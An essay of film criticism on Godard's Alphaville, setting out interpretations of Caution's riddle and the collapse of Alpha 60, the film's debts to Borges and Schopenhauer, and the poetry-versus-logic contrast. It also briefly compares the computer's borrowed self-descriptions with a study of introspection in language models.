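Alphaville has stopped working by the time Natacha says "Je vous aime", apparently because of a riddle Caution puts to Alpha 60 in his last interrogation. He describes something that does not vary by day or by night, and for which the past represents the future. It goes forward in a straight line, yet arrives having come full circle.

Alpha 60 replies that it does not know what this is. In Gómez Muller's transcription, it adds that several of its circuits are looking for the solution and that it will find it. Caution warns that if Alpha 60 succeeds, it will destroy itself at the same moment, because it will have become "mon semblable, mon frère" ("my fellow, my brother"). Alpha 60 tells him he can't leave because the door is locked, but he breaks through it.

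Alpha 60 first answers Caution's riddle like a machine with a routine job to do. About ten minutes later on screen, as the city fails around it, it announces that time is the substance of which it is made, which sounds like a solution to the riddle. Summaries of the film, however, often say that the computer is defeated by something beyond its understanding. Unifrance, the organisation that promotes French cinema abroad, says the riddle involves something Alpha 60 cannot comprehend, namely poetry.

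### Time, poetry or a person

Neither Caution nor Alpha 60 states the answer outright. Silverman thinks it is temporality, the condition of existing in time. Gómez Muller narrows this to lived time, which is time as a person experiences it rather than as clocks measure it. Unifrance mentions poetry but also says the key is the idea of the individual self, which the citizens have lost.

| Proposed answer | Does not vary by day or night | The past represents the future | A straight line that comes full circle |
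|---|---|---|---|
| Temporality (Silverman and Farocki) | Fits: time passes at night as it does by day | Fits if memory shapes what comes next | Half fits: time goes forward but never arrives |
| Lived time (Gómez Muller) | Fits badly: an hour is longer for someone lying awake | Fits: people expect things on the strength of what they remember | Fits a life, which runs one way and ends, as it began, in not existing |
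| Poetry (Unifrance) | Fits a printed poem, though Caution credits poetry with turning night into light | Fits loosely: old words serve new feelings | Fits the recital, where Natacha speaks of going straight ahead while she circles a table |
| The individual self (Unifrance) | Fits: people wake up as the same person | Fits: what people have done is the best guide to what they will do | Fits a life, as above |

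Silverman supports her answer mainly by pointing to how Godard made the film. He used the Paris of his day as the city of the future, took his hero from old detective stories, and gave Natacha a future by having her remember. This explains why the past represents the future in *Alphaville*, but not why the past should represent the future in general.

The grammar slightly favours the self as the riddle's answer. In the French that Watkin transcribes, the second clause begins "pour qui", and after a preposition French normally uses *qui* for people and *lequel* for things. The English versions lose this hint that Caution's "something" is a person, although "pour qui" may only be loose speech.

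Caution's warning also suggests that the answer is not poetry. Answering "poetry" would not make a computer anybody's brother, and Alpha 60 already files poems and quotes writers. Caution's phrase comes from the last line of "Au lecteur" ("To the Reader"), the poem that opens Charles Baudelaire's *Les Fleurs du mal* (1857). The line addresses a "hypocrite reader", words that Caution leaves out. Baudelaire calls this reader his brother because both of them know the same monster, boredom, which afflicts people who feel time passing.

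The best answer is therefore a self that knows it lives in time. Farocki reaches this answer more directly by comparing the scene with the story of Oedipus, in which the answer to the Sphinx's riddle is man. The Sphinx asked what goes on four feet in the morning, two at noon and three in the evening. Caution's riddle is almost the reverse, since his creature stays the same at all hours. The Sphinx dies when Oedipus solves her riddle, whereas in Alphaville the one who finds the answer dies.

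### How an answer could destroy a computer

Dickson's dying instruction was to make Alpha 60 destroy itself. The riddle does this if three premises are true:

1. Alpha 60 cannot leave a problem unsolved.
2. To solve this problem, it must come to know itself as a being in time.
3. Nothing that knows itself in this way can still be Alpha 60.

The film supports Silverman's claim that Alpha 60, given a riddle, "cannot not solve it". The computer keeps searching for the answer even after Caution has told it that the answer will be fatal, though perhaps it doesn't believe him.

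The claim about self-knowledge is much weaker. Alpha 60 could print the word "time", or "man", and be right without learning anything about itself. Oedipus, for example, correctly answered a riddle about what he was, but lived in Thebes for years before he learned who his parents were, and that knowledge ruined him. Caution could reply that naming the answer doesn't count as finding it, since he has said that whoever finds it becomes his brother. But then the riddle can only help Alpha 60 towards self-knowledge, and something else has to turn a correct answer into a discovery about what Alpha 60 is.

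Silverman argues that the discovery is fatal because a computer stands outside time and yet consists of memory, so it can neither look back nor forget. Once Alpha 60 understands this, its need to calculate and predict conflicts with a past and a future that it can't control. This describes the conflict well, but people who plan, remember, and know that they will die live with the same one and still function.

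The premise makes more sense if Caution means that Alpha 60 will stop being what it is. When Alpha 60 spoke of destroying ordinary men, it meant transforming them. Caution now reverses this, telling the computer that a transformation will destroy it. Alpha 60 has taught that only the present exists, so it can't go on ruling by that doctrine once it discovers that it is made of time. This would explain an abdication or a change of policy, but not a power cut.

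### Not a paradox

In a standard science fiction scene, the hero defeats a computer by giving it something it can't work out. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Paradox* calls this a cliché and cites Gordon R. Dickson's story "The Monkey Wrench" (1951), which uses the ancient paradox of the liar. A man who says "I am lying" is telling the truth if he is lying, and lying if he is telling the truth, so a machine that has to label the sentence true or false will never finish. The same sentence disables an android in the 1967 *Star Trek* episode "I, Mudd".

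In the same encyclopedia's entry on *Alphaville*, Caution likewise beats the computer's logic with "his own illogic", and the entry includes a cross-reference to the one on paradox. But the riddle is not illogical. Like any ordinary riddle, it gives a true description in misleading terms and has an answer. The liar paradox stops a machine because it has no consistent solution, while Alpha 60 breaks down after solving the riddle. If Caution had wanted only to exploit the computer's inability to drop a problem, he could have done what Spock does in another *Star Trek* episode and ordered it to compute pi to the last digit. Pi has no last digit, so the computer would have kept calculating forever without reaching an answer.

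Some of the machines listed by Memory Alpha, a *Star Trek* reference site, are more like Alpha 60. Captain Kirk makes the computer M-5 recognise that it has killed people, against the ethical principles it took from its designer, and it shuts itself down. Like Alpha 60, M-5 stops because it has reached a true conclusion about itself. But M-5 condemns itself under a rule it already accepted, whereas Alpha 60 has to accept something its own teaching denied.

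### Did the riddle do it?

Silverman points out that Alpha 60's memory is already breaking down when Caution first leaves the computer complex, before the last interrogation. After the riddle, Caution shoots his way past the guards and kills von Braun, the person best able to repair the machine. The final speech comes only after this. A viewer who had missed the riddle could attribute the collapse to the earlier memory failure and von Braun's death.

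The speech is the best evidence that the riddle damaged Alpha 60, because a failing memory alone would not lead it to announce that it is made of time. The speech is good evidence that Alpha 60 solved the riddle, but weaker evidence that solving it caused the damage.

It is similarly unclear why the inhabitants collapse. While Alpha 60 speaks of time as its substance, Godard shows people who can no longer stand or walk properly, and Gómez Muller suggests that an unbearable awareness of time has reached them too. Caution gives a plainer reason in his voice-over. The inhabitants depended on electricity, and Alpha 60 ran the supply. He says that some have died or suffocated for lack of light, and that the rest are moving like ants, at a crazy speed.

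### The beginning and end of one essay

Alpha 60's doctrine of time and its last speech both come from Borges's *A New Refutation of Time*, an essay in which he tries to prove that time does not exist. The computer's lecture about the present and the turning circle follows the essay nearly phrase for phrase, including the assurance that nothing harmful can take the present away. Borges is quoting the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's *The World as Will and Representation* in that passage, so the computer's official creed is nineteenth-century metaphysics.

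In Schopenhauer's image, a straight line touches the top of the turning circle, and the point where they meet is the present. Godard kept the circle in Alpha 60's lecture but left out the line. Caution's riddle then combines a straight line with a circle, so he may be restoring the missing line. This could be a coincidence, since Schopenhauer's line stands still while Caution's "something" advances. Éluard's verse about going straight ahead is at least as likely a source.

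Borges takes back his refutation of time in the closing paragraph. He begins with "And yet, and yet" and admits that denying time is a secret consolation. He finds our destiny frightening because it is irreversible and made of iron. Time, he writes, is the substance he is made of. It is a river, a tiger and a fire, and he is all three. He concludes that the world is unfortunately real and that he is unfortunately Borges.

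Alpha 60's final speech closely follows this paragraph by Borges, whose Spanish text Harper's printed in *Borges on the Challenge of Temporal Succession* (2008), but it changes some of the wording. In Gómez Muller's transcription, the computer says the river carries it along but concludes "I am time", where Borges has "I am the river". The speech keeps the tiger, omits the fire, and replaces "I am Borges" with "I am I". Zissman rightly credits Borges but presents his wording, including the fire, as the computer's.

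The most important change comes at the start, where Alpha 60 replaces Borges's frightening *destiny* with a frightening *present*, the one thing its lecture had called safe. Borges's remark about consolation also suggests why a computer might have wanted to believe in an eternal present. In the lecture, Alpha 60 worries that words may change their meanings and calls itself and its listeners "dreadfully unique", and Silverman hears its talk of an eternal present as a refuge from these fears. The refuge was never very secure, because Alpha 60 had to deny the past and the future in sentences that used both tenses. Borges notes the same difficulty in his own essay, where he says language is so full of time that perhaps no line does without it.

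Nearly all of Alpha 60's last words are someone else's, so they can't show by themselves that it has understood them. Language models raise the same doubt when they describe their own states, because they have learned from vast numbers of people describing theirs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic looked for a test that did not depend on fluency. He recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated exchange, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the concept about a fifth of the time, with few false alarms. Some of its reports about itself therefore depended on its internal activity, which imitation alone would not explain. But it failed on most trials, and naming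 an injected concept takes far less than understanding that one exists in time. Fluent talk about self and time is poor evidence of understanding unless someone can check it against the state it describes, and no one in Alphaville inspects the computer's internal workings to do so.

### Poetry on both sides

The main objection to reading the film as a contest between a poetic man and a logical machine is that both talk like poets throughout. Alpha 60 quotes Schopenhauer and Borges. According to Unifrance, even the computer's opening line, about legend giving form to a reality too complex for speech, comes from Borges's essay "Forms of a Legend".

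Caution's side is also mixed. During his first interrogation he quotes Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century philosopher, on the frightening silence of infinite space. Watkin points out that Pascal also invented a calculating machine, which makes him a forerunner of Alpha 60. Silverman finds that in this scene it sometimes hardly matters who is asking and who is answering. Watkin also hears a resemblance between the two low, rattling voices and wonders whether the computer's is a parody of Caution's.

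Silverman concludes that "reason" and "emotion" are states of mind open to the computer, the citizens and the secret agent alike, and do not correspond to Alpha 60 and Caution, or to Alphaville and the Outlands. A short scene before the recital supports her. Caution comes back to his hotel with another seductress and finds a control number tattooed on her, which he takes as the mark of the city's most robotic inhabitants. He dismisses her as a machine and tells her to clear off, but she asks "Why?", which is a forbidden word.

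Watkin's objection is harsher. In the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates banish the poets from an ideal city because they stir up appetites that reason ought to control. Watkin argues that Godard takes the poets' side but keeps Plato's assumption that poetry and technical reason can each gain only what the other loses. On this reading, the film's contrast between them is as binary as the city it attacks, which has one button for winter and one for summer. Watkin makes the same complaint about the film's only special effect, the switch to negative images as Alpha 60 fails, because it merely exchanges black and white.

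He prefers the approach of the French philosopher Michel Serres, who held that technology continues myth instead of driving it out. Serres compared the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger with rites in ancient Carthage, where people burned offerings, including children, inside a hollow iron statue of the god Baal. Both events drew a crowd, cost a fortune and involved specially dressed specialists who worked apart from everyone else. The Carthaginians also repeated their sacrifices, as Americans replayed the footage of the explosion. Some of this fits Alphaville well, since engineers in white coats tend the computer like priests and the hotel dictionary doubles as a Bible.

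Watkin is arguing mostly with Godard's own account of the film, and he takes much of his evidence from what is on screen, so his reading is closer to Silverman's than it looks. His complaint about binaries is less convincing than his examples. A contrast isn't mistaken just because it has two sides, and the choice between shooting a widower for crying and leaving him alone doesn't need a middle position. Silverman's account also has two sides, but it places the division within each character.

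The riddle supports her. Caution's threat that Alpha 60 will become his brother would be empty if the machine could never understand what he understands. In that case, it would have kept searching for the answer, and the city would have kept running.
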